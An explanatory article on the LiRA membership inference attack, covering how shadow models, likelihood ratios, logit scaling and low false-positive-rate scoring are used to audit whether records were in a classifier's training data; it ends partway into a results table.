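# The likelihood-ratio membership inference attack (LiRA): how it works and how many shadow models it needs

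## Membership inference and how an attack on privacy is scored

Membership inference means deciding, from a machine-learning model's behaviour, whether a given record, such as a photograph, a hospital file or a sentence, was in the model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) combined several ideas from earlier attacks to build one such method, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA). These tests are called attacks because security researchers devised them, but they are most often used as audits. The auditors already know which records were used in training and want to see how many of them an outsider could identify.

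The target model is the model under test. A member is a record from its training set, and a non-member is any other record. The tester is whoever runs the attack, hostile or not.

### What training does to a record

A classifier is a model that sorts records into a fixed set of labels. CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, birds, dogs and trucks. Given one of these photographs, a classifier for these classes returns ten probabilities that add up to 1. Here, its confidence on a record means the probability it gives the correct label. If the photo shows a dog and the model gives "dog" 0.97, its confidence on that record is 0.97.

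The cross-entropy loss for that confidence p is −log p. The loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. It is zero only when p is exactly 1, and it grows without limit as p falls towards 0.

Training reduces this penalty through many small corrections. The training program takes a batch of records, calculates how to change the model's internal numbers (its weights) to lower the loss on that batch, adjusts them slightly, and moves on to the next batch. Each member therefore directly moves the weights towards high confidence in its own label, usually many times. Training doesn't use non-members, so their loss falls only to the extent that they resemble the members.

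The result is a gap between how a model performs on its training data and how it performs on new data. *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, explains that a model will be disproportionately confident about a person whose record was in its training data. A large gap means the model is overfitted. Good practice shrinks the gap but usually doesn't close it. Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with the standard remedies against overfitting, and it was still 8 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones.

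### Why membership can be a secret

A tester must already hold a record to check whether it was in a training set, but the answer can still reveal something sensitive if the people in that set share a trait. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on the clinical records of people with a particular disease. Anyone who can show that a patient's record was used to train it learns that the patient has the disease. The ICO gives similar examples with dementia and HIV patients, and adds that membership reveals much less when the training data come from a broad slice of the general population.

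Shokri and colleagues also distinguish what a model reveals about a population from what it reveals about the people in its training set. If a model learns a real link between a visible trait and a genetic disease, anyone can use that link to guess about the genes of anyone with the trait, including people whose data the developers never used. No useful model can avoid this, because finding such links is its purpose. Membership inference isolates what the model reveals about a person *because* their record was in the training set, which makes it a good measure of leakage.

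Membership inference was a privacy concern in genetics before it was one in machine learning. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) tested whether a person's DNA was in a pool from many people by measuring only the average frequency of each genetic variant in the pool. At hundreds of thousands of positions, the test compared how close the person's genotype was to the pool and to a reference population, then added up the differences. It could detect people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. Geneticists had been publishing such averages freely, assuming that they hid individuals. According to *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009), the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by shutting off public access to the averages from studies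 they had funded. Some scientists thought this came too late, and others thought it was a heavy-handed response to a tiny risk.

Regulators now ask the same question about AI models. EU data protection law covers only personal data, so a developer benefits greatly if a model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2024), held in an opinion that models trained on personal data cannot always count as anonymous and that national authorities should judge each claim of anonymity case by case. In webinar slides, the EDPB's secretariat (2025) listed resistance to membership inference among the factors an authority can consider.

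Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, question how serious the threat is. They argue that an attacker can't use membership to learn a hidden attribute for certain. If the training data cover only a sample of the population, the details the attacker holds might fit somebody else, so the target can plausibly deny being in the data. If the data cover everybody, membership reveals nothing new. They accept that membership can itself be the secret, as with the records of an addiction clinic. Their objection is strong when the concern is an outsider unmasking a patient, but much weaker when an auditor wants to know which of two training methods leaks more. Even then, the auditor shouldn't read the score as a probability of harm to anyone.

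### The membership game

To compare attacks, researchers need a game with fixed rules. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defined an early version, which Carlini and colleagues adapted. The two players are the tester and a challenger, who acts as referee.

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population of records and trains the target model on it.
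2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, they pick a record at random from the training set. On tails, they draw a fresh record from the same population, one that was not in the training set.
3. The challenger gives the tester the record and its true label, and keeps the coin hidden.
4. The tester may send queries to the target model and may draw more records from the same population. Then the tester guesses: member or non-member.
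5. The tester wins if the guess matches the coin.

Because both kinds of record come from the same population, the record alone carries essentially no hint about the coin, and a tester who ignored the model would win about half the time. Anything above half must come from the model. (Yeom and colleagues were strict about this. In their version a tails record could, by bad luck, also be in the training set, because ruling that out would give a slight edge to a tester who knew which records were common. With a large population the difference is negligible.)

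The rules give the tester a lot. Query access means the tester can submit a record and read the probabilities, without seeing the weights. The tester needs the true label because confidence is the probability the model gives to that label. An outsider would find the third item, more data from the same distribution, the hardest to get. Shokri and colleagues showed that this requirement isn't strict. They made up training records by searching for inputs that the target model classified with high confidence, and their attack on a Google-hosted model of shopping habits still reached 90% accuracy, compared with 94% with better data. Many attacks also assume some knowledge of how the developers trained the target. *ML-Leaks* (2018), for instance, starts by assuming that the attacker can use the same learning algorithm with the same settings.

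An auditor who owns the model already has all of this, and also knows which records the model was trained on. *DIME* (2026), a paper on attacking image generators, points out that outsiders cannot observe true membership in a deployed model, so scoring an attack requires a set-up where membership is known by construction. The usual method is to train on half of a dataset and hold out the other half as non-members.

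### Shadow models and the LOSS attack

A tester who wants to learn how members and non-members differ has no labelled examples from the target model. In 2016, Shokri and colleagues addressed this by training shadow models, which imitate the target by using the same kind of data and the same kind of training. The tester picks the shadow models' training sets and therefore knows which records went into each. Shokri and colleagues ran each shadow model on its own training records and labelled the outputs "in", then ran it on an equal number of other records and labelled those outputs "out". They trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart and applied it to the target model's output to infer membership. They used 100 shadow models for the CIFAR image sets and 10 for a set of Texas hospital stays, and noted that using more would make the attack more accurate but take more computation.

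A year later Yeom and colleagues came close to the shadow-model attack's results without training any shadow models. Their method, which later papers call the LOSS attack, queries the target model once, computes its loss on the record, and calls the record a member if the loss is below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold to the model's average training loss. On CIFAR-10, with equal numbers of members and non-members, 69.4% of the records it called members were members, against 72–74% for the shadow-model attack. Both attacks identified more than 99% of the members.

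An attack that catches 99% of members but is right only 69.4% of the time when it labels an example a member must also mislabel about 44% of non-members. Nobody could act on results with that many false positives. The scores commonly used at the time did little to show this.

### Two error rates and a curve

Two rates describe a membership inference attack's verdicts. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack correctly calls members. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. For example, a crude attack calls a record a member whenever the model labels it correctly. On the CIFAR-10 classifier described above, which labels all of its training images and 92% of new ones correctly, this attack has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 92%.

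Balanced accuracy, the old standard metric, is the average of the TPR and the share of non-members correctly identified, ½(TPR + 1 − FPR). It is 54% for the crude attack.

Most attacks give each record a score, and the tester sets a threshold above which a record counts as a member. With a strict threshold, few records are labeled members, so TPR and FPR are both near zero. Loosening the threshold raises both until every record is labeled a member. Plotting TPR against FPR over all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which is the diagonal for random guessing. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the plot in one number, 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member.

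Carlini and colleagues object to both balanced accuracy and AUC, and they use two imaginary attacks to show why. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and flips a coin for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Attack A's accuracy is 0.1% × 1 + 99.9% × 0.5, which is also 50.05%. The two attacks therefore have the same balanced accuracy, even though A exposes one person in a thousand and B is useless. AUC is no better, because A's is roughly 0.501 (Carlini and colleagues print 51%, which looks like a slip), barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

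The difference appears at strict thresholds. Suppose the tester tolerates an FPR of 0.001%, or one false accusation per 100,000 non-members. Attack A still identifies its certain members, for a TPR of 0.1%. Attack B can only reduce its accusations at random, which leaves it with a TPR of about 0.001%, a hundred times lower. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed, very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They follow computer security, where an attack that reliably exposes a few people has succeeded, whatever its average performance. They also ask for the whole ROC curve with both axes on a logarithmic scale. On a linear plot, FPRs below 0.1% occupy a thousandth of the width, and more than half of the AUC comes from thresholds with an FPR above 50%. A logarithmic axis gives each tenfold drop in FPR the same space.

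Measuring a low FPR requires many non-members. With 25,000 held out, an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 25 false positives and 0.001% to 0.25, so the lowest rates need a larger pool or results from several target models. Papers also use different FPR cut-offs (*DIME* uses 1%), so a TPR can't be interpreted without its FPR.

In 2026 Jebreel and colleagues described scoring at very low FPR as a consensus, but they think it still makes attacks look better than they are, because the game's fair coin makes members far more common than they usually are in practice. This inflates the positive predictive value, the share of accusations that are true. The choice of score also depends on which error is worse. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) uses balanced accuracy when the two errors are about equally serious. For copyright enforcement or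 dataset cleaning, where missing a member is the more serious error, it instead measures how many non-members an attack can rule out while missing almost no members. For auditing privacy leaks, though, the argument for low FPR seems right.

### What the new score did to the old attack

Carlini and colleagues then ran the LOSS attack on their CIFAR-10 classifier, with 25,000 training images as members and another 25,000 images as non-members. Its balanced accuracy was about 60%, but at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was 0%, below the 0.1% expected from random guessing. The attack did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

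The images with the most extreme losses show where the 60% came from. Of the 1% with the lowest loss (about 500 images), which the LOSS attack ranks as the most likely members, only 48% were members. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. The classifier had learned to label all of its training images correctly, so an image it gets badly wrong almost certainly wasn't one of them. The LOSS attack is therefore good at identifying non-members but very poor at identifying members.

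The new score changed the ranking of other attacks. On CIFAR-10, the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 59.6% but a TPR of only 0.3% at an FPR of 0.1%. An attack by Long and colleagues, a real attack similar to Attack A, makes confident guesses only about unusual records. It had a TPR of 2.2% at the same FPR, although its balanced accuracy of 53.5% was the lowest of the attacks compared.

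The LOSS attack fails to identify members reliably because some pictures are easy to classify. Any decent classifier gives a plain photo of a truck a tiny loss, whether or not the photo was in its training set, so a single threshold for all records ranks it among the likeliest members. To judge the photo fairly, an attack needs to compare its loss with the loss the photo gets from models trained without it. LiRA's likelihood ratio makes this comparison for each record.

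## The likelihood ratio for a single record

Take one photograph and its label, and imagine training a classifier on them thousands of times. Each run uses a fresh random sample of other photographs and fresh random starting weights, so each run ends with a slightly different model. In half of the runs the trainer adds the photograph to the sample, and in the other half the trainer leaves it out. The two halves give two distributions over models, which Carlini and colleagues write as Q_in and Q_out. The target model came from one of them, and the tester has to judge which. The evidence is the likelihood ratio:

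Λ = p(f | Q_in) / p(f | Q_out)

Here f is the target model, and p(f | Q_in) is the probability density of getting exactly this model by training with the record. If Λ is 10, this model is ten times as likely to result from training with the record as from training without it. The odds of membership are then ten to one only if members and non-members were equally common to begin with, as they are in the game, where a fair coin decides membership.

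### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no test can beat a threshold on this ratio. Fix the highest FPR you will accept, α. Among all tests that stay within it, the one with the highest TPR calls the record a member when Λ > τ, where τ satisfies

Pr(Λ > τ | trained without the record) = α

The reason is easiest to see as a budget. Every outcome that the tester decides to count as "member" adds something to the TPR and costs something in FPR, and the best plan buys the outcomes with the most TPR per unit of FPR first. Suppose that models trained with and without some record have these losses on it:

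| Loss on the record | Trained with it | Trained without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.01 | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 8% | 30% | 0.27 |
| above 1 | 2% | 50% | 0.04 |

If the FPR can be at most 5%, the tester should say "member" only for the top row, which gives a TPR of 60%. Saying "member" for a third of the cases in the second row instead would give the same 5% FPR but a TPR of 10%.

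### From millions of weights to one loss

Λ is intractable in its original form. Q_in is a joint distribution over all of a model's weights, and a modern classifier has millions of them. The distribution has no formula, and even thousands of trained models are too few samples to estimate it in that many dimensions.

Carlini and colleagues therefore replace the whole model by one number, its loss ℓ on the record being tested. Q̃_in and Q̃_out are the distributions of that loss over models trained with and without the record, and the ratio becomes

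Λ = p(ℓ | Q̃_in) / p(ℓ | Q̃_out)

Shadow models trained with the record (IN models) give samples from Q̃_in, those trained without it (OUT models) give samples from Q̃_out, and a single query to the target model gives ℓ. LiRA then rescales each model's confidence p to φ = log(p/(1−p)), which falls as the loss rises and carries the same information. It fits a Gaussian (a bell curve) to the φ values of each group of shadow models, which requires estimating four numbers per record: the means μ_in and μ_out and the standard deviations σ_in and σ_out.

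### What the optimality argument needs

The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to the exact likelihood ratio, but LiRA computes an approximation. The lemma's guarantee carries over to LiRA only if three premises hold, and in practice each holds only roughly.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies when the tester knows both densities, but LiRA estimates them. Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, treats LiRA as a Gaussian likelihood ratio with estimated parameters and finds that the variances are the weak point. With eight shadow models, each variance is estimated from about four values. Brännvall compared LiRA, which estimates two means and two variances per record, with ratios that estimate fewer quantities, on 12 combinations of dataset and model. At low FPR, the simpler ratios tended to do better with 8 shadow models and the full version with 254. The lemma can't settle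 which is better for a given number of shadow models, because none of them uses the true densities.

The loss must also carry all the evidence that the weights carry. Otherwise a threshold on Λ is the best test only among tests that look at the loss. The main argument that the loss is enough comes from Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*. They assume that training lands on weights θ with probability proportional to

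exp(−(total loss of θ on the training records) / T)

where the "temperature" T sets how random training is. When T is near zero, training nearly always finds the weights with the lowest loss. Now suppose the tester knew all the other training records, and let p(θ) be the distribution of weights after training on those alone. Adding one more record multiplies the probability of each θ by exp(−ℓ(θ)/T), where ℓ(θ) is the loss of θ on that record. The probabilities then need rescaling so that they still add up to 1. Dividing the new distribution by the old one cancels p(θ) and leaves

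log Λ = (τ − ℓ) / T, with τ = −T log ∫ exp(−ℓ(t)/T) p(t) dt

The integral runs over all possible weights t. The result, τ, is a kind of average of the record's loss under models trained without it, weighted towards the lowest losses. τ depends on the record but not on the target model, which enters the formula only through ℓ. Under these assumptions, an attacker who can read every weight (white-box) has no advantage over one who can only query the model (black-box).

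Besides the exponential form, the derivation assumes that each record's membership is independent of the others'. A real tester doesn't know the other training records and has to average over them, so Sablayrolles and colleagues describe the result as asymptotic. Real networks also fit the exponential form poorly, because training follows one path of small steps and often stops early. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021) reached a similar formula from similar assumptions in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, and warned that it did not guarantee optimality.

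The result has still been influential, and Jebreel and colleagues cite it as one reason to review only black-box attacks. But there is evidence that a single loss misses part of the signal. Carlini and colleagues raised their TPR at an FPR of 0.1% by half when they also queried the target on flipped and shifted copies of each picture. They also point to earlier work in which access to gradients or to intermediate versions of the model improved the AUC, but leave open whether such access helps at low FPR. So the loss is a very good single number to use, but nobody has proved it sufficient for real networks.

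Finally, the shadow models should be trained the same way as the target, on data from the same source. Carlini and colleagues tested this on CINIC-10, a dataset that adds 210,000 ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10. The attack did about as well when the shadow models and the target shared no training pictures. When the target had trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models on the ImageNet pictures, the TPR at low FPR fell, though the AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.78 for reasons they could not explain. Guessing a slightly wrong architecture or the wrong optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, made little difference. A wrong guess about data augmentation, the random flips and shifts that trainers apply to pictures, hurt the attack most.

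An auditor who owns the model avoids these mismatches but can still overestimate the risk. Auditors usually draw the training sets of the target and all the shadow models from one fixed pool of records, often taking half of the pool each time. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such models are more alike than models trained on fresh samples from the population. By classical sampling theory, the part of the variance that comes from the choice of records shrinks by the fraction of the pool that each model uses, so training on half the pool roughly halves it. The two bell curves are then too narrow, and the record looks easier to identify than it is. In the paper's experiments, the uncorrected AUC overstated the risk more as the fraction grew.

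### Easy, hard, typical and odd records

The likelihood ratio uses a separate pair of curves for each record, and these differ enormously between records. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) gave each record a memorisation score, which is the chance that a model labels the record correctly after training on it, minus the chance after training without it. Retraining for every record would have taken millions of runs on a dataset of 50,000, so they trained 2,000 to 4,000 models on random 70% subsets and, for each record, compared the models trained on it with those trained without it. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training pictures scored 0.3 or more. The high-scoring pictures were a mixture of atypical pictures, outliers and mislabelled pictures.

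Removing those memorised pictures also lowered the models' accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Developers therefore can't get rid of memorisation without losing accuracy.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the exercise with the loss in place of the label. They trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and plotted the losses for four pictures, in one colour for the models that had trained on the picture and in another for those that had not. The pictures differ in two ways. An inlier has a low loss even when the model never saw it, while an outlier has a high one. A picture that is easy to fit has a very low loss once the model has trained on it, and one that is hard to fit keeps a higher loss. All four combinations exist:

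- For an easy inlier, the loss is low with or without training, so the two curves overlap and the loss says little.
- For an easy outlier, the loss is high without training and very low with it, so the curves stand far apart.
- A hard inlier has a fairly low loss without training, and training doesn't push it down far.
- A hard outlier starts high, and its loss stays well above that of the easy pictures even after training.

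The LOSS attack applies a single loss threshold to every record. Suppose the target model's loss is 0.001 on an image of a plain truck and 0.3 on an image of an oddly posed dog. The attack ranks the truck image as the likelier member, even if models trained without it have the same loss on it. If models trained without the dog image have losses around 4 on it, then 0.3 is strong evidence that the target model was trained on it.

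Ye and colleagues used a dataset of shopping habits to check which records a global threshold misses. They compared an attack that sets a threshold for each record with two attacks whose thresholds ignore the individual record. About 450 training records were detected on most target models by the per-record attack alone, and these had higher losses than the records the other two attacks detected. To measure how exposed each record was, they trained 50 models with and without it and tested how well they could tell the two groups of models apart. The 450 records were the most exposed. The roughly 125 records that only the other two attacks detected were less exposed than training records picked at random.

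### Corrections that only shift the loss

Before LiRA, Sablayrolles and colleagues had already adjusted for the record by turning their τ into a practical attack that compares the target's loss with a threshold for that record. They trained 30 shadow models, about 15 with each picture and 15 without, and took the threshold that best separated the two groups, which lies near the midpoint of the IN and OUT means. On CIFAR-10 the attack was right 77.6% of the time, against 77.1% with one global threshold. Because the gain was so small, they used the global threshold for their larger ImageNet experiments. Carlini and colleagues later compared the two by TPR at low FPR and found the per-record version far better.

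*On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and colleagues, 2021) drops the IN models. Its attack takes the target model's score on a record and subtracts the average score from models trained without that record, often just one model. If the target does well on the record and the other models do equally well, the difference is near zero and the record is probably a non-member.

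Both methods shift each record's score and leave its scale alone. What that loses is clear from the Gaussian ratio when the two curves have the same standard deviation σ, a case that Brännvall works out:

log Λ = ((μ_in − μ_out) / σ²) × (φ − (μ_in + μ_out)/2)

The right-hand factor is the midpoint correction, on the φ scale. The left-hand factor converts distance from the midpoint into evidence, and it varies from record to record. If two records are both 1 above their midpoints, a shift-only attack gives them the same score. But Λ is about 55 for a record with a gap of 4 between its means and a standard deviation of 1, and about 1.3 for a record with a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.

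Later papers describe the resulting mistakes. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) reports that subtracting the reference average sharply raises the scores of some non-members with medium or large losses, which the plain LOSS attack would have rejected. This is to be expected for records on which models disagree a lot, because the target may beat the average by a wide margin through luck alone. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) notes that easy members and hard non-members can overlap, since both can have low calibrated scores.

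Carlini and colleagues found that replacing the shift with the full Gaussian ratio nearly tripled the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% when they used both IN and OUT models, but made no difference when they used only OUT models. The first result conflicts with the formula of Sablayrolles and colleagues, under which the shift should be enough because the factor 1/T is the same for every record.

Ye and colleagues use the spread of the record's losses on OUT models, setting the threshold so that a share α of those losses lies below it. This doesn't assume that the losses follow a Gaussian, and unlike LiRA's raw score, it gives the tester a threshold for a chosen FPR before seeing any results. But with N models, the smallest share that the tester can measure directly is 1/N, so 256 shadow models can't support an FPR of 0.1%. Ye and colleagues address this by smoothing, either by interpolating between the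 observed losses or by fitting a Gaussian, as LiRA does. Interpolation doesn't solve the problem, because its threshold never drops below the lowest observed loss, and the record's loss on a new OUT model will be lower than all N observed losses about once in N + 1 tries. The Gaussian can give a lower threshold, but that threshold is accurate only if the Gaussian fits the tail of the losses. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, with 29 models for each attack, their method had a higher AUC than LiRA and a similar TPR at low FPR.

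### One threshold, many false-positive rates

An auditor who has computed Λ for thousands of records usually applies one threshold to all of them. In the membership game, a record comes from the same population whether or not it is a member, so the probability of drawing it appears in both the numerator and denominator of the game's likelihood ratio and cancels, leaving Λ for that record. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a single threshold on exact values of Λ therefore gives the highest overall TPR for a given overall FPR.

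The overall FPR is only an average, however, as Jälkö and colleagues prove, and the rates behind it can differ greatly. Suppose each record's two bell curves have equal widths and the auditor calls a record a member when Λ exceeds 10. The error rates then depend on the gap between the means:

| Gap between the means, in standard deviations | FPR for that record | TPR for that record |
|---|---|---|
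| 1 | 0.25% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 44% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 92% |
| 8 | 0.0009% | 99.99% |

Λ seldom reaches 10 for any record, member or not, when the curves nearly coincide, and a non-member almost never looks like a member when they are far apart. If the four kinds of record are equally common, most false positives come from those with gaps of 2 and 4.

Jälkö and colleagues recommend a different score for pooled results. They subtract the OUT mean from each φ, divide by the OUT standard deviation, and flip the sign if the IN mean is lower than the OUT mean. If the Gaussians fit, every non-member's score then follows the standard normal distribution, so every record has the same FPR at a given threshold. In their experiments, pooling the ordinary LiRA scores gave a higher TPR than the true average of the per-record TPRs at that FPR, because a single threshold on Λ allows more false positives on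 the records where they bring the most true positives. The rescaled scores came close to the true average. An auditor comparing two training methods in the game can use the pooled figure from the ordinary scores, but it doesn't give the error rate for one named person.

### Which records separate most

To compare records, Carlini and colleagues reduce the two curves to one number:

d = |μ_in − μ_out| / (σ_in + σ_out)

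When d is 1, the gap between the means equals the sum of the two standard deviations. In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, Tobaben, Jälkö and colleagues (2024) prove that if the two curves have the same shape and width and the tester has unlimited shadow models, a record's TPR at a fixed FPR depends only on the gap divided by the spread. For bell curves at an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is about 2% when d is 0.5, 14% when d is 1 and 82% when d is 2.

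Carlini and colleagues used d to study what makes a record easy to identify. They added 1,000 unusual pictures at a time to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, trained shadow models on the enlarged set and computed d for each added picture. Ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with correct labels clustered near 0. Correctly labelled pictures from CINIC-10, which show the same kinds of object but come from ImageNet, had somewhat higher values. Randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, had higher values still, and randomly labelled CIFAR-10 test pictures had the highest.

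The last result makes sense given how training works. If a picture of a dog is labelled "truck", the rest of the training set pushes the model away from that label. A model that never saw the picture gives "truck" almost no probability, and a model trained on it can fit the label only by memorising it. For the CIFAR-100 pictures, the other records don't push the model as strongly towards or away from the label.

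The rest of the training set matters for ordinary records too. Ye and colleagues attacked many models that had trained on the same highly exposed record, each alongside a different random sample of other data. The attack worked on some models and failed on others. The average training loss was about the same in both groups, but the losses on the training records most similar to the exposed one differed sharply.

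## Making model confidence fit a Gaussian

For each record, LiRA fits two Gaussians to small samples, usually of 128 values or fewer. This works only if the values are roughly Gaussian. Raw confidences aren't, so Carlini and colleagues first convert them to φ.

### Four numbers instead of two distributions

A tester could use the shadow models' values directly, for example as a histogram, instead of fitting Gaussians, which take four numbers per record. This fails at the high φ values that would support a strong accusation. Suppose 128 OUT models give a photograph φ values with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest will be around 4.6. If the target's φ is 5.5, the OUT histogram is empty there, so the OUT density is zero and Λ is infinite. Λ would also be infinite at 4.9, which is much weaker evidence. With Gaussians, and an IN curve of the same width centred on 6, Λ is about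 37 at 4.9 and about 400 at 5.5.

The same lack of extreme values limits the thresholds of Ye and colleagues at low FPR. A Gaussian puts the cut-off for an FPR of 0.1% at 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, even if no OUT model gave a value that high. Long and colleagues tried to set thresholds for such low FPRs with cubic splines, smooth curves drawn through the observed values. Carlini and colleagues object that splines easily overfit and become inaccurate beyond the last observation. They estimate that their Gaussian version matches the attack of Ye and colleagues with 400 times fewer shadow models.

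### Confidence, loss and log-odds

Confidence can't exceed 1, and good classifiers push it very close to 1. Suppose four OUT models give a photo's true label 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999. A Gaussian with the same mean (0.972) and standard deviation (0.042) has about a quarter of its area above 1. It also places 0.99 and 0.9999 only a quarter of a standard deviation apart, although the model with 0.9999 confidence gives the wrong labels a hundred times less probability.

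The cross-entropy loss, −log p, has a similar problem. When p is near 1, the loss is almost equal to 1 − p, so the losses of confident models cluster just above zero and those of the few less confident models form a long tail to the right.

The fix takes two steps. Dividing p by 1 − p gives the odds, which have no upper limit. Taking the logarithm of the odds then removes the lower limit as well:

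φ = log(p / (1 − p))

| Confidence p | Loss | Odds on the true label | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 9,999 to 1 | 9.21 |

Each extra nine adds about 2.3 to φ, so the four confidences from the example are now almost evenly spaced.

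The formula also has a natural meaning inside the model. A classifier's last layer computes a raw score z for each class, which can be any number. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by dividing e^z for each class by the sum of e^z over all classes. In the ratio p/(1 − p) that sum cancels, which leaves

φ = z_y − log Σ e^(z_y′), summing over every class y′ other than the true one, y

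So φ undoes the squeezing and returns the true class's raw score minus a combined score for its rivals. (Confusingly, engineers call the raw scores "logits", and mathematicians call the function log(p/(1 − p)) the logit.)

This derivation does not guarantee a Gaussian distribution. Carlini and colleagues plotted all three quantities and found that only φ looked like a pair of Gaussians. Five years later, *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still calls φ a standard choice, for the same reason.

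A tester who knew the exact IN and OUT distributions would get the same Λ from the confidence, the loss or φ, because converting between these scores multiplies both densities by the same factor at any given value, and the factor cancels in the ratio. The choice of score matters only because LiRA replaces the exact distributions with Gaussians, and it matters most at low FPR. When Carlini and colleagues ran their attack with different scores, the AUC always came out between 68% and 72%, but the TPR at low FPR varied by orders of magnitude.

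A tester could also leave the loss or confidence untransformed and fit a different curve. Brännvall tried this with 64 shadow models on six combinations of dataset and model, fitting exponential and gamma distributions, which cover only non-negative values, to the loss, and a beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1, to the confidence. The Gaussian on φ did best on all six. On CIFAR-10 its TPR at an FPR of 1% was 12.9%, and none of the others got above 2.0%, although their AUCs were only 0.03 to 0.07 lower. The comparison changes the scale and the curve together, so it can't show which matters more. For a theoretical analysis, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, model the whole list of class probabilities with Dirichlet distributions, which describe sets of fractions that add up to 1. They describe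 LiRA's Gaussians as an assumption made to get a practical algorithm.

### Avoiding rounding errors

In the common 32-bit number format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so a confidence of 0.999999999 rounds to exactly 1. Then 1 − p is 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Carlini and colleagues add a tiny constant inside each logarithm to prevent this, but that alone would give every such record the same φ, whatever the model's true confidence.

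They therefore use the fact that the probabilities add up to 1, and sum the other classes directly:

φ = log p_y − log Σ p_y′, again over every class other than y

The 32-bit format is far more precise near 0 than near 1. If a model gives each of nine wrong classes a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the sum is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and φ comes out as 20.8, where the direct formula would have hit its limit. Summing the wrong-class probabilities requires the probabilities of all the classes. A tester who sees only the true label's probability, a case Zhu and colleagues treat separately, has to use the less stable formula.

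Where the raw scores are available, a simpler quantity works about as well:

hinge score = z_y − max z_y′

The hinge score is the true class's raw score minus the highest raw score among the other classes. φ instead subtracts log Σ e^(z_y′), summed over the other classes, which is a smooth version of the maximum. This sum's logarithm is never below the maximum and, with nine other classes, is at most log 9 ≈ 2.2 above it. For example, if the true class scores 12, one other class scores 3 and the remaining eight score 0, φ is 8.7 and the hinge score is 9. Carlini and colleagues recommend the hinge score whenever the tester can read the raw scores, because it is easier to compute reliably.

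### Querying altered copies

With data augmentation, a model learns from flipped and shifted copies of a picture as well as the original. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the training program could mirror a picture and shift it by up to four pixels in either direction along each axis, giving 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 versions. A tester can also query the target on these versions, an idea that Carlini and colleagues took from Choquette-Choo and colleagues.

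Querying m copies gives m values of φ. For each group of shadow models, LiRA then fits an m-dimensional Gaussian with a separate mean for each copy and the same spread in every direction. Statisticians call this Gaussian spherical. The log of the ratio is

log Λ = Σⱼ [ (φⱼ − μ_out,ⱼ)² / 2σ_out² − (φⱼ − μ_in,ⱼ)² / 2σ_in² ] + m log(σ_out / σ_in)

where j runs over the copies. Each copy adds evidence according to how much closer its φ lies to the IN mean than to the OUT mean, measured in units of spread.

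The spherical form treats the copies as independent measurements, but a model that is unusually confident about a photo will tend to be confident about its mirror image as well. If two copies always gave the same φ, the formula would count one piece of evidence twice and turn a Λ of 10 into 100. With many copies, Λ is therefore too extreme to read as literal odds, though it can still rank records well. Allowing for the correlations would mean estimating 171 variances and covariances per group for 18 copies, or 13,203 for all 162, from about 128 models in each group.

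On CIFAR-10, the online attack, which uses both IN and OUT models, improved as follows:

| Queries per picture | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|
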